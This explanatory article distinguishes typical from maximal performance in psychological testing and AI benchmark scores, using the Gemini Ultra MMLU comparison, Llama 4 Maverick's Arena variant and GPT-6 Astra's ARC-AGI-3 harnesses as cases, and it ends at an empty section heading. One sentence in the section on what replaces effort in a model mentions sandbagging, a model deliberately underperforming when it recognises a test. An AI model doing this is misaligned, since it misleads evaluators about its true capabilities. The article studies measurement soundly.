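# Typical and maximal performance as two things an AI capability score can measure

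## What typical and maximal performance mean for people and for AI models

Typical performance is how well a person or system does from day to day, and maximal performance is the best they can do under favourable conditions. Psychologists have distinguished the two since the middle of the twentieth century, because an employer who tests applicants on their best behaviour learns something different from what a supervisor sees in the months after hiring. A similar distinction arises in testing artificial intelligence. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, may solve 40% of a set of problems when a tester pastes in each one with a one-line request, and 70% after specialists have rewritten the request and connected the model to suitable software. Both scores can be correct, because the first is closer to typical performance and the second to maximal performance.

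In measurement science, a *measurand* is the quantity to be measured, together with the conditions that define it. The length of a steel rod is an incomplete measurand because steel expands as it warms, so a complete one also specifies the temperature, such as 20 degrees Celsius. An AI *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. Public reports of benchmark scores often leave out the conditions, such as how many attempts the model had, who wrote its instructions and what software ran it.

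The omission matters most for two kinds of statement. A *safety claim* is about how dangerous a model is, for example that it cannot help anyone carry out a given kind of attack. A *product claim* tells buyers or users how well a model will work for them. Safety claims seem to require evidence of maximal performance and product claims evidence of typical performance, though real cases complicate both. The comparison with psychology helps organize those cases, but AI researchers have not adopted it as doctrine, and it does not hold in several respects.

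### Cronbach's two kinds of test

The American psychologist Lee Cronbach distinguished maximal from typical performance in his textbook *Essentials of Psychological Testing*, published in 1949 and again in 1960. Tests of maximal performance, which include tests of intelligence, knowledge and skill, measure how well people do at their best, so the tester encourages candidates to score as high as they can. Tests of typical performance are used to find out "not what the person can do but what he does", as Cronbach put it in a passage quoted in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008). Cronbach's example was courtesy, since nearly any applicant can be polite during an interview, but the employer wants to know how polite they are on an ordinary working day.

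Cronbach used the distinction between typical and maximal performance to classify tests. In 1988 the industrial psychologists Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied it to job performance. They argued that people show maximal performance when they know they are being evaluated, have accepted instructions to try their hardest, and work for a period short enough to stay focused on the task. People show typical performance when they are largely unaware of any evaluation, have not been told to do their best, and are measured over a long period.

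The three conditions rest on a simple theory, which Klehe and Anderson set out in *Working Hard and Working Smart*. Job performance depends on ability and motivation, and motivation consists of choosing whether to put effort into a task, how much effort to put in, and how long to keep it up. Each condition removes one of these choices. A worker under observation can hardly do something else, an instruction to go all out sets the level of effort, and a brief test doesn't require persistence. With everyone highly motivated, the remaining differences between people should mostly be differences in ability. On an unobserved afternoon, workers make all three choices themselves, so the differences between them reflect motivation as well.

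The first data came from a study of supermarket cashiers by Sackett and his colleagues, summarised in *Predicting Top Performance* (Xu, 2010), a master's thesis on sushi chefs. They collected records on 635 newly hired and 735 established cashiers from 12 supermarket chains. They measured maximal performance with a job sample test at the till and typical performance from the record of four weeks of daily work. Both measures covered speed and accuracy in processing items. In the two samples, the correlations between typical and maximal performance were 0.14 and 0.32 for speed, and 0.11 and 0.17 for accuracy.

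A correlation of 1 would mean that one measure predicts the other perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it does not help predict it. Even the highest of the four correlations means that the test accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in daily speed (0.32 squared). The individual measures were highly reliable, so noise does not explain the weak correlation. Ranking cashiers by their best few minutes would have been a poor guide to who served customers quickly in an ordinary week.

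Later studies found a closer relation. Beus and Whitman's (2012) meta-analysis, *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, found a corrected correlation of 0.42, which leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in one kind of performance unexplained by the other. The strength of the correlation depended on task complexity, the type of measure and the study setting. The timing features they examined made no meaningful difference, which fits a little poorly with a theory that includes a short test among its three defining conditions. As the theory predicts, ability was more strongly related to maximal than to typical performance.

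### Ability and motivation

Klehe and Latham aimed to test the theory in a real setting without the mismatches of earlier work. They measured the teamwork of 167 students in the first term of an MBA programme at a Canadian university. Four or five fellow students anonymously rated each person on 13 behaviours, from 0 ("almost never") to 4 ("almost always"). For typical performance, the raters came from the student's study group, which had worked together for four months without knowing that its members would evaluate one another at the end. For maximal performance, they came from a different group, which had worked together on a five-day project worth a quarter of the grade in one course. The instructor told students at the start of the project that their peers were assessing them and that the ratings would count.

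Klehe and Latham measured ability with tests of teamwork knowledge and practical judgement, and motivation with interviews about choices students had made or expected to make in future dilemmas. In their statistical model, ability predicted maximal performance with a weight of 0.65, and motivation did not reliably improve the prediction. Both predicted typical performance, with weights of 0.29 for ability and 0.33 for motivation. The two kinds of performance correlated at 0.34.

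The result fits the theory well, but the evidence on motivation is its weakest part. Only 79 of the 167 students gave interviews, because a change of e-mail system lost an unknown number of replies and the attacks of 11 September 2001 cut short the interviewing. The interviews also recorded only which choices people made, not how hard or how long they worked. Students' stated intentions did correlate with maximal performance, at 0.25, and the correlation disappeared only when the model accounted for ability. The theory also predicts that scores will bunch together on a high-stakes project because everyone's motivation is at its highest, but they did not bunch significantly. The average rating did rise, from 3.20 to 3.37.

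In a 2007 laboratory study, Klehe and Anderson measured how motivation changed when people were observed. Volunteers at a psychology department searched the websites of two computer retailers for prices, and the experimenters made the task tedious by blocking the quick-search function. Eight people walked out, most of them complaining of boredom, and 138 supplied usable data. Each participant worked alone for about 45 minutes. Then the experimenter came back, watched for five minutes and left again. Participants found 0.65 correct prices a minute before the visit, 0.87 during it and 0.70 afterwards. They spent 70% of their time on the task before the visit, 82% during it and 59% afterwards.

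The correlations were also as expected. Scores on a knowledge test correlated with output at 0.50 during the visit, 0.33 before it and 0.25 after it. Time spent on the task predicted output better when people were alone.

Yet these people did not perform at their best in every respect while they were observed. They worked harder, but Klehe and Anderson found that their search strategies were less efficient than in the last, unobserved period. Someone who combined the effort of the observed period with the strategy of the unobserved one would presumably have done better than in either. In another experiment, which Klehe and Latham describe, evaluation made people anxious, and the anxiety lowered their performance. So even for people, a score from a test under "maximal" conditions may be below the true maximum.

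### What the critics found

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli acknowledged that typical and maximal performance are ends of a continuum, so "maximal" means "closer to the maximal end than something else". Earlier studies had used the label only for tests lasting from a few minutes to a couple of days. Klehe and Latham applied it to a full working week because raters need time to form a reliable opinion of somebody's teamwork, though they knew the longer period would weaken the contrast with typical performance. A 1993 study by DuBois and colleagues defined maximal performance without a test, as the level people reach when the job demands the most of them. Xu gives the example of accountants in the weeks before the tax return deadline.

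A more damaging objection is that field studies generally did not compare typical and maximal performance cleanly. In a 2007 review, Sackett concluded that a clean comparison needs reliable scores for both, measured by the same method, at the same level of detail and at the same time. Some field studies had measured maximal performance on a different skill from typical performance, some in an assessment centre instead of on the job, and some at a different date. Laboratory studies could control all this, but an experiment of an hour or two cannot capture how people work over months. Mismatched measures usually lower a correlation, so flaws in the studies may explain part of the gap between 0.42 and a perfect correlation of 1.

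Neither objection removes the distinction. The cleanest field study, Klehe and Latham's, still found a modest correlation between typical and maximal performance, and different predictors for each. But the objections do show that the two terms mean little until somebody states the conditions. Klehe and Latham add that the right selection method depends on the job. For fire-fighters and other emergency staff, they recommend tests of knowledge, which predict maximal performance. For jobs that depend on steady daily work, they suggest structured interviews.

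### What takes the place of effort in a model

A cashier who scans slowly on a dull afternoon could scan faster with more motivation. Motivation does not affect a language model in quite this way. The model computes its output from the input text and its *weights*, the numbers set during training, and does not get bored. But the same weights can produce very different results depending on the setup in which people use them.

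The most visible of these additions is the prompt, the text that goes into the model. It may contain only the question, or it may add worked examples, advice on method and a request to check the answer carefully. An instruction to try hard, one of the three conditions for maximal performance in people, is one of many lines a prompt could include.

The *harness* is the software that feeds the model its task, keeps its memory and gives it tools. A model can only write text on its own, but a harness may let it run the code it has written, read the error message and correct the mistake.

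Performance also depends on the model's budget, meaning how much text it may produce before it answers, how long it may run, and how many attempts it gets. If a model solves a programming task 40% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts is correct is 78% (1 − 0.6³). A user benefits from the extra attempts only if they can recognise the correct solution, for example by running an automatic test of the program. Otherwise, the gain appears only in the score recorded by an evaluator who has the answers. In practice the gain is smaller, because attempts are not independent and a model fails some tasks every time.

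The last addition is *fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples and so changes its weights. Experiments with deliberately locked models offer some evidence about whether an ability that appears only after fine-tuning belongs to the original model.

Evaluators use the word *elicitation* for work to bring out a model's best performance, whether through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. The main difference from psychological testing is that the effort comes largely from the tester rather than the test-taker, so a low score may reflect too little effort by the evaluator as easily as a weak model. *Under-elicitation* occurs when evaluators stop too early and the score understates what the model can do.

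Two of the psychologists' three conditions apply poorly to AI models. Most workers perform at their best when they know they are being evaluated, but a model that recognises a test could underperform on purpose, which safety researchers call *sandbagging*. Short tests help people because people tire. Models do not tire, although they may lose track of a very long task, and extra time and computation usually raise their scores, so the maximal condition for a model tends to be long and expensive.

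Training raises a person's best performance only slowly, but a model's best performance under elicitation can improve within a week, without any change to the model, if someone writes a better harness.

Models are easier to study than people in one respect. A tester can copy a model, start every copy from the same state, give each the same tasks, and change only the prompt or the harness. This meets requirements that Sackett found were rarely met in field studies of workers.

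A correlation of 0.42 across workers describes rank order, so those who do best in a test are often not those who do best in daily work. Disputes over AI scores are more often about level, meaning how much one model's result rises when conditions improve, which limits how far the psychologists' numbers can help. Under pressure, the average MBA student gained only 0.17 points on a five-point scale, but the ranking of students changed a good deal. With models, either the ranking or the level can change, and evidence about one is not enough to establish the other.

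AI research makes a distinction similar to Cronbach's, between capability and *propensity*, a systematic tendency such as an appetite for risk or a habit of answering questions outside one's knowledge. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the two differently. The probability of success rises steadily with capability, but for a propensity it is highest within an ideal band and falls on either side. In the paper's example, a system chooses between 10 dollars for certain, an even chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. These options are worth 10, 15 and 5 dollars on average, so an extremely cautious system and a reckless one will both choose badly.

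Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then shifted the propensities of six families of language models in one direction or the other. They predicted success on tasks better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. This resembles Klehe and Latham's finding that ability and motivation jointly predict typical performance. Still, the distinction between capability and propensity is not the same as the one between maximal and typical performance, because a propensity is a trait of a model, while typical performance is an average of results that users' habits affect as much as any trait of the model does.

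### The two quantities in symbols

Let M be a model and c a condition, meaning a complete statement of the prompt, the harness, the budget and any extra training. The success rate s(M, c) is the share of tasks of a given kind that M would complete under c if the supply of such tasks were unlimited. A benchmark score estimates s(M, c) from a limited number of tasks, so it has random error.

Typical performance is the average of s over the conditions of real use, with each condition weighted by how often it occurs:

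typical(M) = Σ w(c) × s(M, c)

Here w(c) is the share of use that takes place under condition c, and the shares add up to 1.

Maximal performance is the highest success rate under any condition that a stated budget B of effort, money and access allows:

maximal(M, B) = the highest s(M, c) among all c within B

The definition of maximal performance has to include the budget. Without one, a team could fine-tune the model on the test answers, or have a human expert do the work and call the expert a tool, and every model would have a maximal performance of 100%. Maximal performance on a budget of one afternoon and maximal performance on a budget of a million dollars are different quantities, even for the same model.

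Nobody observes maximal performance directly, because evaluators can try only some of a practically endless supply of conditions. The highest score they reach is the *best-elicited score*. Since every condition they tried lies within the budget, this score is, apart from random error, a lower bound on maximal performance. It can fall short by any amount, because an untried prompt or tool might have done better. Testing more conditions can raise this bound but not lower it. One success under one condition shows that a model can do something, but showing that it cannot requires an argument about all the conditions nobody has tried.

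The *default score*, at the other end, is the result of one attempt per task with a plain prompt and no adaptation to the model. The *elicitation gap* is the best-elicited score minus the default score. Default scores take little effort to produce and are easy to compare across models. Readers tend to take them for typical performance, but there is no general reason why the two should agree, since a plain prompt is one condition and real use covers many. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 on the same day because two different harnesses ran it, and customers also use a model through a particular harness.

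Even the wording of a question can affect the result. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference rather than a simple reading, because treating it as evidence of ability already assumes a theory of how ability shows itself in a test. In their own theory, the result on a question is the sum of the model's true accuracy on that question, a shift due to the wording, and random error. They define true accuracy as the average over all natural ways of putting the question. If the benchmark contains each question in only one wording, the first two terms cannot be separated, because raising the true accuracy by a few points and lowering the wording effect by the same amount leaves the predicted results unchanged.

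To measure the size of the problem, Jo and Wilson ran seven small open models on eight tasks from two established benchmarks, using both the original questions and reworded versions. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the score on the original wording differed systematically from the average over rewordings. The difference reached 15 percentage points, and its direction varied. On one task, two models scored higher on the original wording than on the rewordings on average, while a third scored lower.

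Jo and Wilson found the same kind of bias in GPT-4.1, a far larger model, though they tested it on only two datasets. They show that a steadier model needs fewer rewordings for a fair estimate, so the problem may shrink as models improve. Their "true accuracy" is a narrow form of typical performance, in which only the wording varies. However, the reworded questions were artificial and were not weighted to match what users type. Real use also differs from a benchmark in many other ways, so the error could exceed 15 points.

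### A worked example

People use a hypothetical model in three ways. Most type a plain request, some have learned to write a carefully tuned prompt, and a few run the model in an agent harness, which lets it work through many steps with tools.

| Condition | Success rate | Share of use | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 40% | 70% | 28 points |
| Tuned prompt | 55% | 20% | 11 points |
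| Agent harness | 70% | 10% | 7 points |
| Typical performance | | | 46% |

The default score is 40%, typical performance is 46%, and the best-elicited score is 70%, so the elicitation gap is 30 points. Maximal performance is unknown, but it is at least 70% for any budget that includes the agent harness. An advertisement that claimed 70% would be accurate for one use in ten. A safety report based on the default score would understate the ability already available to some users by 30 points.

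Typical performance depends on both the model and how people use it at the time, so it can change while the weights stay the same. If the agent harness comes to account for 70% of use and the plain prompt for 10%, the average rises from 46% to 64% (4 + 11 + 49). A figure from last spring may be wrong by autumn.

The default score can also be higher than typical performance. Benchmark questions are usually complete and neatly written, while real users' requests often are not. Suppose the plain prompts people type succeed only 20% of the time, compared with 40% for the neat versions in the benchmark. The average falls to 32% (14 + 11 + 7), eight points below the default score. A published default score may therefore overstate or understate the performance customers get, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

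Which of two models is better can also depend on the quantity being measured. A second model that succeeds 50% of the time under all three conditions would beat the first on the default score, by 50% to 40%, and on typical performance, by 50% to 46%, but would lose under the agent harness, by 70% to 50%. A buyer whose staff will type plain requests should choose the second model, while a regulator concerned about the most skilled users should worry more about the first.

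### Why the best of many scores runs high

The example so far has treated success rates as known. In practice, evaluators see only scores, and choosing the highest of several scores introduces its own error.

Suppose an evaluator writes ten prompts for the same model, each with a true success rate of 40%, and scores each prompt on 100 tasks. The standard error, which is the usual size of the random deviation, is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. By chance, some prompts will score around 36% and others around 44%, and the evaluator will keep the one with the highest score. If the ten results are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The chosen prompt will therefore score about 47.5% on average (40 + 1.54 × 4.9), although its true success rate is only 40%.

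Statisticians call this *selection bias*. Anyone who compared the top score with the true rate of 40% would report an elicitation gap of 7.5 points that does not exist. The error grows with the number of prompts tried. With a hundred equally good prompts, the best score would average about 52%. The error shrinks as the number of tasks increases, and on 1,000 tasks the best of ten scores would average about 42.4%.

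The figure of 47.5% assumes that the ten errors are independent, but they usually are not, because evaluators tend to run every prompt on the same 100 tasks. An unusually easy batch raises all ten scores together, and this shared error does not help one prompt beat another. If the errors of any two prompts correlate at 0.5, the best score averages about 45.3%. Real differences between conditions also reduce the bias. In the worked example, the agent harness is 15 points ahead of the tuned prompt, and on 100 tasks this real advantage would put it first nearly every time. Selection bias does the most harm when evaluators compare many small variations, and much of prompt-writing consists of such comparisons.

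Sackett made the same point about people. If he can score seven free throws out of ten when he concentrates, a lucky run of ten out of ten does not raise his maximal performance to ten. The maximum is the level that a person can produce on demand. Several of the field studies that Klehe and Latham criticise made this mistake by treating the highest of a series of ordinary measurements as maximal performance. Such data cannot show whether a high value came from luck or from maximum effort.

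The remedy is a *held-out set* of test tasks that nobody uses while choosing prompts, tools or training. The evaluator picks the setup that scores best on the first 100 tasks, then runs it once on 100 new ones. Luck on the first batch does not carry over to the second, so the new score in the example averages the correct 40%. A single new score still has a standard error of 4.9 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. This method requires extra tasks, which can be hard to get when each takes an expert days to write. The bias also returns if the evaluator looks at the held-out result, adjusts the prompt and tries again, because the held-out tasks are then being used to choose the prompt.

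Under-elicitation pushes a best-elicited score below the maximum, and selection bias pushes it above the true rate of the condition that produced it. These errors need not cancel, and a held-out set addresses only selection bias. If the agent harness scores 70% on 100 held-out tasks, the usual approximation puts its true success rate above 62.5% with 95% confidence, and maximal performance must be at least as high as that rate. No similar calculation gives an upper limit on maximal performance, because under-elicitation comes from conditions nobody has tried, and testing on more tasks does not reduce it.

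## Launch scores of Gemini Ultra and Llama 4

In December 2023 Google introduced Gemini, a family of language models built to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4. Google claimed that the largest, Gemini Ultra, was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, biology and history. MMLU's developers had put human experts at 89.8%. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the models, reported 90.04% for Gemini Ultra, compared with a previous best of 86.4%, set by GPT-4.

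Both numbers may be correct, but they come from different procedures.

### Two ways of running MMLU

The 86.4% is a *five-shot* score, the usual kind for MMLU at the time. The evaluator puts five sample questions into the prompt, each followed by the letter of the correct answer, and then adds the test question. The model replies with one letter. The samples contain no reasoning and mainly show the model the answer format.

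Google labelled its own procedure CoT@32, where CoT stands for *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The model works through each question 32 times, and because it picks its words partly at random, the chains sometimes end on different letters. If the share of chains that agree on one letter passes a threshold, that letter counts as the answer. Otherwise the evaluator takes the letter to which the model gives the highest probability without any reasoning. Suppose the threshold is 60%. If 24 chains end on C, their share is 75% and C is the answer. If the chains split 13, 10 and 9, the largest group has only 41%, so the letter chosen without reasoning counts instead.

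The team set the threshold for each model on a separate batch of validation questions, so the test questions served as a held-out set. It also ran GPT-4 through the same procedure, using OpenAI's paid interface in November 2023. The results table in the report therefore has four figures for the two models:

| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five sample questions, one short answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
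| CoT@32 | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points in the first row, and Gemini Ultra leads by about the same margin in the second. In its text, Google compared Gemini Ultra's score from the second row with GPT-4's score from the first. This mismatch added 0.9 points to Gemini Ultra's lead, the amount GPT-4 gained from CoT@32. The choice of procedure mattered far more because it determined which model scored higher.

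Two further procedures in the report's appendix make the result look more fragile. When each model gave its most likely letter, Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% and GPT-4 84.2%. A majority vote over 32 chains gave Gemini Ultra 85.0% and GPT-4 87.3%. Adding the fallback to a first guess raised Gemini Ultra's score by five points and put it in the lead, but didn't raise GPT-4's. The Gemini Team attributes this to written reasoning, which it says can make a model worse on questions where its chains disagree. That may well be true of Gemini Ultra, but the model led under only one of the four procedures, the one its developers had devised.

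The claim that Gemini Ultra outperformed human experts depends on the same procedure. Under the other three procedures, the model fell about five or six points short of the human score of 89.8%. Under this one, it passed that score by 0.24 points. Even on 10,000 questions, a score near 90% has a standard error of 0.3 points, which is larger than that margin, and the human score is itself an estimate.

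Google printed the procedure beside every figure, so a patient reader could see when two models had been tested differently. This happened on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, as well as on MMLU. The report's introduction gives Gemini Ultra's MMMU score as 62.4%, more than five points above the previous best model, GPT-4V, which scored 56.8%. Gemini Ultra's score came from a vote over 32 answers to each question, while GPT-4V gave one answer. With one answer per question, Gemini Ultra scored 59.4%, which roughly halves the lead.

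Google was more cautious with HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the sensible continuation of a short passage. Gemini Ultra scored 87.8% with ten examples, compared with the 95.3% reported for GPT-4. The team found that a hundred extra training steps on web pages matching HellaSwag's training questions raised Gemini Ultra to 96.0% with one example, against 92.3% for GPT-4 in the same format. Google treated the extra training as contamination and put 87.8% in its table. Both the fallback rule and the extra training raised a score, and Google, which was selling the model, decided which kinds of help were legitimate.

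### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, responded within days. Its blog post *Steering at the Frontier* (12 December 2023) reported 90.10% for GPT-4 on MMLU, 0.06 points above Gemini Ultra. That difference, six questions in ten thousand, is far too small to rank the two models.

The method built on Medprompt, a prompting recipe that Microsoft researchers had developed for medical exams and described a month earlier in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) sets out its three steps. For each test question, software finds similar questions with known answers and adds them to the prompt. Each of these examples includes a chain of thought that GPT-4 wrote. The model then answers several times, with the answer options shuffled each time, and a vote decides the final answer. Shuffling keeps a bias toward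 one position, such as option A, from deciding the vote.

GPT-4 scored 89.1% using Medprompt with five calls to the model per question, and 89.56% with 20 calls. To pass 90%, Microsoft added a set of simpler prompts and a rule for combining the two kinds of answer according to the model's confidence in each. Microsoft acknowledged that the Gemini Team had used a related idea. The work, including tests on five other benchmarks, took "just a couple of days".

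The post showed that GPT-4's best score was at least 3.7 points above 86.4%, but it was a flawed comparison. The final rule needed GPT-4's confidence scores, which OpenAI's customers could not yet obtain, so none of them could have reproduced the 90.10% on the day Microsoft published it. Microsoft said that access would follow. Its researchers also used different kinds of prompts for different benchmarks, so the post reports the best score they elicited on each one.

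The name "GPT-4" also covered more than one system. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Google's table listed GPT-4 at 67.0% and Microsoft reported 87.8%, both with no examples in the prompt. The 21-point gap probably reflects a newer version of the model, since Microsoft's MMLU chart lists the November 2023 version and Google's table cites a figure reported earlier. The newer version, rather than the prompts, may also account for part of Microsoft's MMLU score.

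Together, the two publications indicate that Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 tied on MMLU when both were heavily elicited, and that GPT-4 was level or slightly ahead when each model gave one answer to a short prompt. Neither comparison shows the 3.6-point lead for Gemini Ultra that Google's prose implied.

### Llama 4 Maverick in the Arena

The second launch involved a different kind of test. Chatbot Arena, a public website run by a group now called LMArena, has no exam questions. A visitor types any request, receives two answers from unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports and online games. On the scale that the Arena uses, the chance that model A beats model B is

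P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. Two models with equal ratings each win half of their contests, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64%.

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. In its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta praised the model's ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", which put that version second on the site. Testers soon noticed that the model on LMArena was not the one they had downloaded. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had labelled the tested model as optimized for conversation.

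LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, it complained that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the published answers as longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the ratings to remove the estimated effect of length and formatting on votes, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth.

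LMArena then tested the version that Meta had actually released. On 12 April it ranked 32nd.

A rank of 32nd sounds worse than it was, because many neighbouring models had nearly equal ratings. The Decoder pointed out that older Qwen models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an ordering few programmers would have accepted. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models the institute was tracking at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed uneven results on hosting services that had not yet set up the new models properly.

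Marking rules also affected the scores. The testing firm Artificial Analysis at first rejected multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began accepting them, its overall score for Scout, a smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43 and its score for Maverick rose from 49 to 50, though neither model had changed.

Months later Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). LeCun was in open dispute with Meta's new AI leadership, so he is not a neutral source, but on the Arena rating his account agrees with what the testers had found in April. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg afterwards "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization" (Small, 2026,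 *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*).

### Twenty-seven private variants

The affair drew attention to how companies prepared for the Arena. Later that month, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million contests covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected contests from the live site between January and March 2025 to identify models that companies were testing under false names. They counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google, plus another 16 from Meta on the Arena's separate image leaderboard. They found none from academic laboratories.

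A company that tested privately could publish only the score of its favourite variant. This can cause selection bias, and the two sides disagreed mainly about the size of that bias. Several members of Singh's team worked at Cohere, a smaller developer with its own models in the Arena. The team submitted the same model twice under different names, and the copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model received ratings of 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

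LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected much of this, arguing that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error and so differed only by ordinary noise. By LMArena's analysis, a company that tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and the gain would shrink towards zero as new visitors voted on the published model. LMArena also objected that the paper's original simulation drew ratings from bell curves whose spread the researchers had picked, so their choice determined the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues now describe a simulation built from artificial votes, with a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, although a summary in the paper still gives about 100 points from 10.

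The operators are right that noise alone produces a moderate gain. The margins around Cohere's identical copies, about 21 points either way, imply a standard error near 11 points. If Meta had tested 27 identical models with that precision, the best would have scored about 21 points too high on average, enough to predict a 53% win rate against an equally good model. New votes would lower the inflated rating, much as a held-out set does, but only gradually if the site pools them with the old ones.

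But a company's variants differ in ways that voters notice, so picking the best one yields a real advantage in the Arena, which new votes will confirm. The operators consider this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That defence holds only if the developer then releases the variant it picked. Meta did not, and selection noise of 11 or 21 points can't plausibly account for a drop of thirty places. The operators also wrote that they had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the 1417 score of Meta's unreleased variant.

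The other dispute was about data. Developers who run their Arena models on their own servers see what visitors type, and Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data. To measure the effect of training on such data, they trained versions of one model with different shares of Arena conversations in the training mix. Raising the share from nothing to 70% lifted the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark modelled on the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. Arena objected that Arena-Hard consists of 500 fixed questions judged by a language model, not by human voters. Singh and colleagues' answer is that results on the two correlate at 98.6%. But a high correlation across many different models does not guarantee that a gain from training on Arena-style text would be as large with human voters.

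### Two different errors

Google and Meta made different mistakes, which need different remedies. In the notation s(M, c), Google compared two models under two different conditions c. Each score described a system that existed, and a developer willing to pay for 33 answers to every question could in principle have had the 90%. The remedy is either to use the same procedure for every model or to give each model its best procedure within the same stated budget. These two methods can produce different winners, as they did here, so a company that uses only one in its launch table still gets to choose which.

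Meta's error was in the model M, not the test conditions c. The Arena score of 1417 belonged to one set of weights, and the download contained another. Every model in the Arena faced the same visitors, voting and formula, and no standardisation of test conditions would have caught the difference. The only remedy is to test the file or service that customers receive. Meta accurately labelled the tested model an "experimental chat version", though whether such a phrase is enough in an advertisement is partly a legal matter.

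The experimental version is also a poor guide to Maverick's best performance. Its extra training was meant to win votes, and at least part of its lead came from the length and formatting of its answers. Someone who downloaded Maverick could have trained it further, but Meta's launch post did not give the training method. The score of 1417 therefore measured neither the typical performance a buyer would get nor a maximum the buyer could reach.

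### What changed afterwards

LMArena announced new rules in April 2025, and Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* confirms that it updated its rules and retested the plain model. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena said it also planned to state publicly that any developer may test several variants before release, to mark retired models, and to label a new score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. That label would have applied to Meta, which tested 27.

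The plans fall well short of what Singh and colleagues wanted. They had asked the operators to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. Under Arena's proposal, a developer could still test dozens of variants and show the public only one. A provisional label deals with the noise in the winning score but does not stop a company from releasing a different model. When *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025, its abstract no longer named Meta and attributed the 27 variants to "one provider".

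For exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU, the larger change came from the models themselves. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to produce a long chain of thought before every answer. *From Medprompt to o1* reports that o1-preview with a plain prompt scored well above GPT-4 with Medprompt on medical benchmarks. Worked examples, which had helped GPT-4, made o1 worse, while voting over several answers still helped but was expensive. The default score of a model like o1 already includes part of the gain from CoT@32, and giving every model in a launch table the same five sample questions would now put models like o1 at a disadvantage.

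## GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of machine reasoning, published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on its benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, with the same weights, tasks and scoring rule. The foundation ran the tests itself, whereas Google and Meta each picked the figures they advertised.

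### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, turn-based puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced it to test how well an agent handles unfamiliar tasks. Players aren't told the rules or the goal. They take actions, see how the grid changes, and work out what the objects do and how to win. People get a screen and buttons, while a model receives each grid as text and replies with an action. The designers kept language and outside knowledge out of the games, so a model can't get far by recalling facts.

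Human testers solved every game in ARC-AGI-3. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

Finishing a game does not earn full marks. The score, called *relative human action efficiency*, compares the number of actions the model used with the number a person needed. The Decoder reported at the launch that the formula squares this ratio:

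score on a level = (human actions / model actions)²

The human figure is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 20 actions and the model takes 40, the model gets a quarter of the marks (0.5²). A model that takes many extra actions before finding the solution therefore scores badly even when it finishes.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps a separate Semi-Private set for official scores. It serves as a held-out set, although the companies whose models are tested receive the tasks through their servers and must agree not to store them.

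### What the official harness deleted

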